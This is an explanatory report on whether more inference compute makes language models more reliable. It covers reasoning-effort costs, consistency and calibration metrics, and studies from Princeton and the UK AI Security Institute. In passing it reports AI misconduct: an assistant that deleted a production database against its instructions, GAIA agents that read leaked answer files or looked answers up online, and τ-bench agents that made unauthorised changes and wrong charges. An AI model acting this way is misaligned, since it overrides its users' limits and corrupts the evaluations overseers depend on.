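# Reliability and inference cost in large language models: does more compute buy trustworthiness?

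## What reliability and inference cost mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in small units called tokens, which are often fragments of words. After its developers train it, the model answers requests, a stage called inference. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, and engineers usually measure it in tokens or dollars.

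A buyer can spend more on inference by letting the model reason longer before it answers, having it answer the same question many times, using a second program to check the answers, or choosing a more expensive model. Any of these may raise accuracy, which is the share of tasks done correctly, averaged over runs. But accuracy alone is a weak basis for relying on a system. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several incidents in which systems that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in use.

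### How a model spends computation

For each request, a model first processes the input tokens (the question, the developer's instructions, and any documents or earlier conversation), then generates output tokens one after another. A reasoning model, which is trained to write intermediate reasoning before its answer, also generates reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Customers cannot read these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. OpenAI bills a 300-token answer with 3,000 reasoning tokens as roughly 3,300 output tokens, according to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on its community forum.

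*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, an output of 3,300 tokens costs 9.9 cents, of which 0.9 cents is for the 300 tokens the customer can read. A customer can also pay for a request and receive no readable text if it reaches its token limit during the reasoning. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

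Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model thinks. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar scale for the Claude models. At low effort, the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at max, there is no constraint on how deeply it thinks. The levels are labels without a common unit. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium when a customer left the setting out, whereas Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Fable 5.

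OpenAI also writes that its models adapt within a level and use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Measurements so far suggest that this adaptation is weak. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort levels and then looked only at the tasks that a model had solved at every level, where extra effort could not improve success. The highest level still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They concluded that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that shrinks when the task is easy.

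Raising the effort setting makes one attempt longer. The alternative is to make many short attempts at the same task. In a long attempt, each token can build on the ones before it, so the model can correct a mistake, but an early mistake can also affect everything after it. Separate attempts don't build on each other, though they may still fail in the same way because they come from the same model. The user then has to choose an answer, either by majority vote or with a verifier, which is a test, program or model that accepts or rejects answers. Some products hide this choice from the customer. OpenAI's pro mode, which is independent of the effort setting, puts more model work into one final answer and bills all of that work at the ordinary token rates.

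Running a model as an agent adds to inference cost. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold typically resends the whole history to the model at each step. For example, if every step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step run processes 55,000 input tokens in total and a twenty-step run processes 210,000, nearly four times as many. Providers reduce this cost by discounting input that they have recently processed and cached.

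Cost figures for single questions do not carry over to agents. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of cost across its reasoning-enabled benchmark runs. Sun and colleagues found a very different split when GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent on software repairs. On the tasks it solved at every effort level, the mean cost rose from $0.27 at low effort, including $0.17 for input, to $1.24 at the highest, including $0.60 for input. The runs also grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost by increasing the number of calls. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

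### Tokens, dollars and seconds

The bill for a task is simple to write down. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gives it for $N$ runs as

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( p^{\text{in}}\, T^{\text{in}}_i + p^{\text{out}}\, T^{\text{out}}_i \right)$$

where $T^{\text{in}}_i$ and $T^{\text{out}}_i$ are the input and output tokens of run $i$, reasoning included in the output, and the two $p$ are prices per token. Cached input needs a third term at its own lower price. Even the token counts need care. In the cost accounts of the physics benchmark *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), text that a tool-using model generated in earlier rounds appears as input to the later ones, so the output column shows only the last round.

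Token counts show how much a model reads and writes. They are a fair measure of compute within a single model, but not across different models. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard approximation that generating one token takes $2N$ arithmetic operations in a model with $N$ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By this approximation, a model with 70 billion parameters does ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 7 billion.

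Costs in dollars can be compared across models, but the advertised price per token predicts them poorly because models write different numbers of tokens. A model priced at $5 per million output tokens costs 10 cents if it writes 20,000 tokens, while one priced at $15 costs 6 cents if it writes 4,000. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of the pairings, up to 28 times as much. Moon cites a later version of the study with 336 comparisons, in which about one in three reversed. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that "lower-priced" in its own comparisons refers to token rates, not cost per solved task.

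For most purposes, cost per correct answer is the better measure. It is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of correct answers, which equals the mean cost per attempt divided by accuracy. Moon gave 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each, without specifying an effort setting. The model got 137 of 150 right at a mean cost of 7.0 cents per call, or 7.7 cents per correct answer. The costs had a long tail, with a median of 4.1 cents per call and a maximum of 53.3 cents.

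Time is a third measure, and it doesn't always rise and fall with tokens and dollars. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same model with the same capabilities at up to 2.5 times the output speed, for a premium. Claude Opus 5.5 in this mode costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the premium was up to six times the standard rate when the mode first appeared, for Opus 4.6. A customer who switches it on pays more to get the same number of tokens sooner. Ten attempts run in parallel use about ten times the tokens of one attempt and take roughly as long as the slowest of the ten.

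People who run models on their own hardware pay for computing time. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates the price of its local runs from the hourly rent of a graphics processor ($3.49 in July 2026) and separately measured speeds for reading input and generating output. On such hardware, faster generation lowers the bill, whereas fast-mode customers pay more for speed.

### The four parts of reliability

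In engineering, a system's reliability is classically the chance that it will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not yet fit this definition. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of conditions over which to calculate a failure rate. As a working substitute, they propose twelve metrics in four groups, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

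Other authors use "reliability" more narrowly. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) uses "reliable inference" to mean one of the four groups, trustworthy estimates of uncertainty, and not merely accurate predictions. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because in the AI literature it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. A narrower sense of that word is enough for judging what extra compute achieves. In this sense, a system is trustworthy for a given use if it is correct, consistent, candid about uncertainty and rule-abiding enough for someone to rely on it for that use.

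Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way. If each of $T$ tasks is run $K$ times and $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks.

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The formula counts only passes and failures, so five different wrong answers to one question count as perfect agreement. The study's early preprint used a different formula, which, according to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overestimated the variance and so gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all pass or all fail. Consistency figures from the preprint cannot be compared with current ones. Three more metrics in this group measure whether runs use the same kinds of action,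 take them in the same order, and consume similar resources.

Some variation remains even after developers turn off deliberate randomness. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next token) to zero. Outcomes still differed between runs because of factors such as arithmetic rounding and the changing load on the provider's servers.

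Two related measures come from repeated runs. If a task succeeds with probability $p_t$ and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^{\,k}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Princeton researchers treat pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability.

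Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under disturbance to accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues disturbed their agents by injecting tool failures, changing data formats and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. Because robustness is a ratio, it doesn't measure how accurate an agent is overall. An agent that solves 40% of tasks both before and after rewording scores 1.0, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8 even though it still solves far more tasks.

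Predictability covers the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task, and they score the ratings in three ways. For calibration, they sort the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence $\bar c_b$ in each bin with the share of successes $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

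where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin. An agent whose "80%" answers succeed 80% of the time has no error in that bin.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A tie conventionally counts as half, so confidence that carries no information scores 0.5. The formula in the Princeton paper gives ties no credit, which lowers the scores of agents that often report the same confidence.

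The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared gap between confidence $c_i$, written as a number between 0 and 1, and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of success. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better throughout.) The Brier score is harder to interpret when comparing models of different strength, because it improves with accuracy even when an agent is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. For example, an agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%.

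Safety in the Princeton scheme has a narrow meaning, which is that failures do bounded harm. One metric is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of its rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. The other measures how severe the violations were. The combined score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity. It can mislead, because an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a grave one (severity 1.0) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would also hide rare disasters.

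### Two agents with the same accuracy

Three invented agents illustrate how much accuracy leaves out. Agent A always solves the same eight of ten tasks, stating 100% confidence on those and 0% on the two it always fails. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8 and always states 80% confidence. Agent C always fails and always states 0% confidence.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
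| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

These are long-run values. With only five runs per task, B's measured consistency would average about 0.49, because small samples make consistency look higher than it is.

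A and B are the two extremes possible at 80% accuracy. For any average accuracy $a$, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between $(2a-1)^2$ and 1, and pass^k anywhere between $a^k$ and $a$. The range for consistency is narrow only when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. At 1% or 99% accuracy, for example, consistency cannot fall below 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but reply that current models are far from that limit on realistic agent tasks.

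They consider an agent like A far more manageable, since its owner can find the tasks it fails and send those to a person. That preference depends on the setting. If there is a dependable verifier and a failed attempt does no damage, B's owner can retry and will almost always get a correct answer within five attempts, while A will keep failing the same two tasks. For an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, every attempt has consequences, and A is clearly safer.

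B's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. B's tasks are all equally likely to fail, so no forecast made from the task alone could do better. Telling the good runs from the bad would require examining the finished work.

Agent C is useless, yet it scores perfectly on consistency, calibration and the Brier score. If it does nothing, it also breaks few rules. Princeton says explicitly that an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. In a milder case, the agent with the lowest accuracy on the tracker's leaderboard, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for an agent with 50.3% accuracy. A consistency score therefore cannot show trustworthiness unless it is reported with accuracy or pass^k.

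### Two questions about paying more

"Does more compute make a model more reliable?" can mean either whether more expensive models are more reliable than cheaper ones, or whether the same model becomes more reliable when it uses more compute on each answer.

The first question requires comparing different models, but Moon points out that the provider, architecture, token price and reasoning mode can then all change at once. If the more expensive model does better, the cause may be its training rather than the compute it used to answer. Most of the Princeton evidence is of this kind. It covers 15 models from three companies and shows that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. The second question requires a single model, with everything but the amount of compute held fixed. The effort setting makes this possible because it lets a customer trade thoroughness against token efficiency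 "with a single model", as Anthropic puts it. Sun and colleagues designed their study this way, using the same tasks, prompts and scaffold at every level.

Price does not measure compute in either comparison. Fast mode costs more without adding any reasoning, and a model with a low list price may generate several times as many tokens as a more expensive one.

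## Are more expensive models more reliable?

Across models, cost only weakly predicts whether a model will get the same result when it repeats a task. It predicts accuracy, and how often a model breaks its rules, somewhat better. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each model cost to run but measured only consistency. The Princeton study measured all four parts of reliability but sorts models by product tier and release date, not by price.

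### Consistency and dollars spent

Fowler and colleagues sent each prompt in 16 benchmarks to each model ten times. The benchmarks cover coding, reasoning, medical calculation, factual questions, instruction-following and agent tasks, and every answer counts as simply right or wrong. If $\bar\phi_n$ is the share of the ten runs that a model got right on prompt $n$, its reliability score is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|2\bar\phi_n - 1\right|$$

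This measure is Princeton's outcome consistency without the squaring, so it gives higher scores. A prompt solved in eight of ten runs contributes 0.6 here and 0.36 under the Princeton formula. The scores ranged from 76.3% to 90.2%. Half of the models appear below.

| Model | Share correct | Mean cost ($) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.0040 | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.0615 | 87.8% |
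| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.0174 | 87.6% |
| Codestral 2508 | 0.44 | 0.1308 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.64 | 0.0014 | 85.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 85.7% |
| Devstral Small | 0.35 | 0.1158 | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.0098 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.0203 | 81.4% |
| Devstral Small 2505 | 0.42 | 0.0051 | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.45 | 0.0098 | 76.3% |

The scores are easier to read as agreement between runs. About 95% of GPT-5-mini's runs ended the same way as most runs on the same prompt, compared with about 88% for GLM-4.6.

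Fowler and colleagues report no significant correlation between reliability and either quality or cost. The published table supports the claim about cost. Codestral cost roughly a thousand times as much to run as Mistral Small and scored half a point higher. Calculated from the table, the correlation between reliability and dollars spent is 0.32, or 0.15 using the logarithm of dollars spent, and neither is distinguishable from chance with so few models.

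The claim about quality is shakier. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.43 between reliability and the share of correct answers, which is just significant at the 5% level. Using only the models' ranks gives 0.34, which isn't significant. The text lists 21 models, but the table has 22 rows because Devstral Small appears twice under slightly different names. Without the row that has no counterpart in the text, the correlation with quality rises to 0.54. So better models in this sample probably were somewhat more consistent. The two Devstral rows differ by 4.7 points in reliability and by a factor of 23 in cost, so the data may contain noise or hidden differences in version.

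A bigger problem is that this measure, like Princeton's, rewards consistent failure. Devstral Small got 35% of its answers right and still outscored GPT-5.1, which got 58% right. GPT-5-mini, which scored highest, was wrong in about 32% of runs, but only about 5% of its runs went against the majority for their prompt. At least 27 of those 32 percentage points must therefore come from prompts that it failed at least half the time, so running it again would rarely have helped. A buyer might read "90.2% reliable" as "right nine times in ten", when the model was right in about 68% of runs.

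The small number of runs also makes every model look slightly more reliable than it is. With ten runs, a prompt on which a model's true chance is exactly 50% contributes about 0.25 on average instead of zero.

Fowler and colleagues used each provider's default settings, which differ in how much randomness and reasoning they allow. GPT-5.1 was less accurate and less consistent than GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, although it is newer and cost more. The most likely explanation is its default setting, though they didn't test this. In the Claude and Gemini families, by contrast, the top model was more accurate and more consistent than the smaller models.

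All eleven authors list Martian, an AI company, among their affiliations. The paper's main argument is that choosing a model separately for each prompt can beat any single model. That argument does not depend on the consistency ranking, so the affiliation matters less for the ranking than for the routing results.

### Accuracy and reliability in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and answers must match a reference exactly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them, and succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state.

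For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded every instruction in five ways, imitating hurried users with typos and abbreviations. In the fault tests, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated failure, such as a timeout or server error, that a retry might fix.

On Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

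Accuracy and reliability are strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.92 calculated from the tracker's 15 rows. More accurate agents nearly always have higher overall reliability scores, but the differences are small. Ten more points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability. This is partly because the overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and the average agent already scores 0.93 on robustness, so a third of the score has almost no room to rise.

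The individual measures differ far more than you would expect from the overall score. The correlations below come from the same worked calculation. With only 15 agents, any correlation under about 0.51 could easily be due to chance.

| Score on the tracker | Range | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 |
| Rule compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.53 |
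| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.31 |

### Confidence, consistency and rewording

Much of the gain in predictability, which looks like the great success of newer models, may simply reflect the Brier score's tendency to improve with accuracy. An agent that always says it is 90% confident would go from 0.43 to 0.83 on Princeton's scale if its accuracy rose from 30% to 80%. That increase spans nearly the whole range of scores on the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but that is hard to accept for predictability.

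Some of the improvement in calibration is probably real. Claude models' confidence matches their results better than other models' does, and Claude Opus 4.7 consistently reports confidence below its actual success rate on GAIA, which would not happen if it always reported high confidence. On τ-bench, though, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed any improvement, which was modest.

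Discrimination is more useful for deciding which answers to check, but it has improved much less. In recent models it rose on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident answers did no better than accepting answers at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has the joint lowest discrimination score, 0.54, though Princeton's treatment of ties may partly explain this.

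Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but the study doesn't test it, and low accuracy could also explain the result, since a weak model fails the same tasks every time. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that model on τ-bench, where it solved 20.5% of the tasks. On the tracker, the four agents with accuracy above 74% all have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while those with accuracy between 44% and 72% range from 0.55 to 0.73. Consistency seems to be lowest at middling accuracy, where a model can solve many tasks but not every time.

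Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Across the tracker, similarity between runs ranges from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. An agent might search, read a file and run some code in every run, but start with a different one each time, which matters to anyone who has to audit its work. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on harder questions, and most models' resource use became less predictable as difficulty increased.

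Most agents recovered from simulated failures and coped with renamed fields. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble, with robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. It did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues offer a plausible reason. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. A buyer whose customers write carelessly should probably test sensitivity to rewording first.

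### Broken rules on τ-bench

Rule-keeping has improved most clearly across model generations. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked each transcript for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and giving in to a customer who pushed for a policy exception. Claude 3 Haiku followed all of its rules in 36% of tasks. Among the eleven highest-ranked agents on Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, compliance ranged from 78% to 99%.

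The most capable model from each company had that company's best compliance score. Among the other models, compliance tracked capability less closely. One agent with 59.2% accuracy complied in 92% of tasks, while another with 73.8% accuracy complied in 88%. Wrong charges and refunds, which customers notice, were the most common violation for every model.

Rabanser and colleagues' harm score is 1 minus the mean severity of tasks with a violation, where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. On the tracker, which combines both benchmarks, ten of the 15 agents score 0.50 or less, so their average violation was of medium severity or worse. This is less reassuring than the paper's statement that most violations were of low to moderate severity. For the best agents, these averages are based on few cases. An agent that complies in 98% of 130 runs, for example, has broken a rule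 in only about three.

The results are therefore good evidence that newer and higher-tier models break fewer rules, but they are a poor measure of how bad the remaining violations are. They also depend on a language model judge that is older than most of the recent models it assessed.

### Corrections and limits

The published results differ from those in the first preprint. The final version adds newer models, corrects the formula for outcome consistency and closes several leaks.

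Because the old formula gave no partial credit, its average was the share of tasks on which all five attempts ended the same way. The team's announcement of the preprint, *New Paper*, reported scores between 30% and 75%. Current scores run from 0.55 to 0.87 because the formula changed, not because the models became more consistent. The old range is still useful because buyers want to know how often repeated attempts agree.

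The leaks affected GAIA. The correct answer to each question was stored in a directory the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell it was being tested. In many cases, agents went straight to public websites that hosted the answers. Princeton removed the stored answers and the revealing paths, and blocked the common sites. It also fixed faults that had worked against the agents, including one that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Leaked answers would inflate accuracy, and probably consistency too, since an agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time.

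τ-bench had faults of its own. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent on the cleaned one. This makes sense for predictability, because an agent that is confident, correct and wrongly marked as a failure looks overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

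With 26 tasks left on τ-bench, each task is worth nearly four points of accuracy, so small differences between agents mean little. Two benchmarks are also too few to support a general claim about reliability. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The tracker averages these to 0.72, which doesn't reflect the model's consistency on either benchmark. The study also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, and another could give a different profile. Customers who run models at a temperature above zero may see less consistency than the study found.

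### Tier, reasoning and price

The worry that better models might be less reliable is older than this study. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, for the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable. In the Princeton results, which include models released up to two years later, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but consistency often did not. Only the consistency result fits the earlier paper's title. "Size" here refers to the study's three product tiers (efficient, frontier and reasoning models), not to parameter counts.

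Tiers are closer to what a customer pays for, so they roughly answer the question of price. Someone who moves from a company's cheap model to its flagship can expect more correct answers, fewer broken rules, and confidence ratings that look better calibrated, but cannot count on steadier outcomes or better warning of which answers are wrong. These findings apply to tiers, and cost can track tier poorly. In Fowler and colleagues' table, the two models that cost the most to run, Codestral and one of the Devstral Small entries, had the third-lowest and the lowest share of correct answers.

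Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. The advantage was also uneven, with no significant improvement in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. Extra thinking may not explain the gap, because the two groups also differ in age and tier, and either difference could produce it. Four of the nine non-reasoning models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, are older than the oldest reasoning model in the study. The reasoning group also contains several flagships and none of the models classed as efficient.

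GPT-5.2 appears twice in the study, once in the non-reasoning group and once, at medium effort, in the reasoning group. This is the only pair that could isolate the effect of extra thinking within a single model, but Rabanser and colleagues average each result into its group and do not compare the two separately.

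## Does longer reasoning make success more dependable?

Letting a model reason for longer usually raises its success rate on hard tasks and changes little on easy ones. It is much less clear that longer reasoning makes success dependable, meaning that a model that solves a task once will solve it again. Few researchers have run a single model repeatedly on the same tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

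### How longer reasoning can help or hurt

With more tokens, a model can break a problem into more steps, check intermediate results and go back to correct errors. But it may also abandon a correct answer or start to rely on an irrelevant detail in the question. Two runs can also diverge at any of the extra tokens.

As a worked example with invented numbers, suppose that a model reconsiders its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and abandoning 5% of the right ones. On a task it gets right half the time, its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. On a task it gets right 90% of the time, its success rate falls to 88.5%. If $r$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $a$ the share of right answers it abandons, a success rate of $p$ becomes

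$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,r$$

This is an improvement only if $p$ is below $r/(r+a)$, about 86% here. So a model that corrects errors at six times the rate it introduces them can still get worse at tasks it already does well.

Extra reasoning can also make a model less consistent even as it succeeds more often. If a task's chance of success rises from 10% to 50%, outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the chance rises from 80% to 95%, consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, and pass^5 from 0.33 to 0.77. Pass^k rises in both cases. Most of the studies below report average accuracy, so their pass^k is unknown.

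### Larger budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software work), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times in each test condition.

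The token limits were 5 to 30 million per run on the main benchmarks and 50 million on a set of 71 hacking exercises. Only The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, had a limit of 100 million. On the main benchmarks, the effort setting stayed high, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. A higher token limit therefore allowed more calls, more tool use and more attempts, but not longer reasoning in each call. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold stopped it after three in a row that meant the same thing.

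The table shows what the models gained from budgets larger than evaluators usually allow. The last column is a calculation that adjusts for how far each budget was raised.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
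| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Results on TerminalBench look nearly flat only because its budget rose by just over a third. All six models were still improving there when they reached the limit, as were all ten models on the hacking exercises. The two large gains are uncertain because their spreads are almost as wide as the gains, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

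A higher limit also doesn't mean a model uses more compute. When the models got no feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On HealthBench, every run ended that way, so the result there was flat partly because the models stopped producing new answers.

### Telling the model whether it was right

McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks under two conditions. In one, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other, they told it whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer.

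Further attempts improved scores on every benchmark. Averaged across the conditions with and without feedback, the gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without. The researchers had removed that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so the models could not find the answer by trying each option. On SWE-Bench Pro, further attempts added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

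Feedback did not make successful runs shorter, and on the two benchmarks where it helped, they took slightly more submissions. It probably helped mainly by keeping the model searching when it would otherwise have stopped at a wrong answer. A software company can provide this feedback by running tests, but it isn't available for questions whose answers are unknown.

The team also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The short runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and HealthBench (78% against 50%), but only about 3 points better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run.

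### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. For a task of average difficulty, estimated reliability rose from the oldest model to the newest by about 60 points on FrontierMath, 22 on both Humanity's Last Exam and the hacking exercises, 15 on TerminalBench and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises, but token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath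 or Humanity's Last Exam.

The comparison is between newer and older models with the same large budgets. It shows that newer models succeed more often on tasks within their reach, but not that a given model becomes more dependable when its budget grows.

The scoring is also generous. A run earns credit if any of its submissions is correct, so one with eleven wrong answers and one right answer counts as a success. The run keeps that credit even if the model later changes its answer, so the published curves cannot fall as the budget grows.

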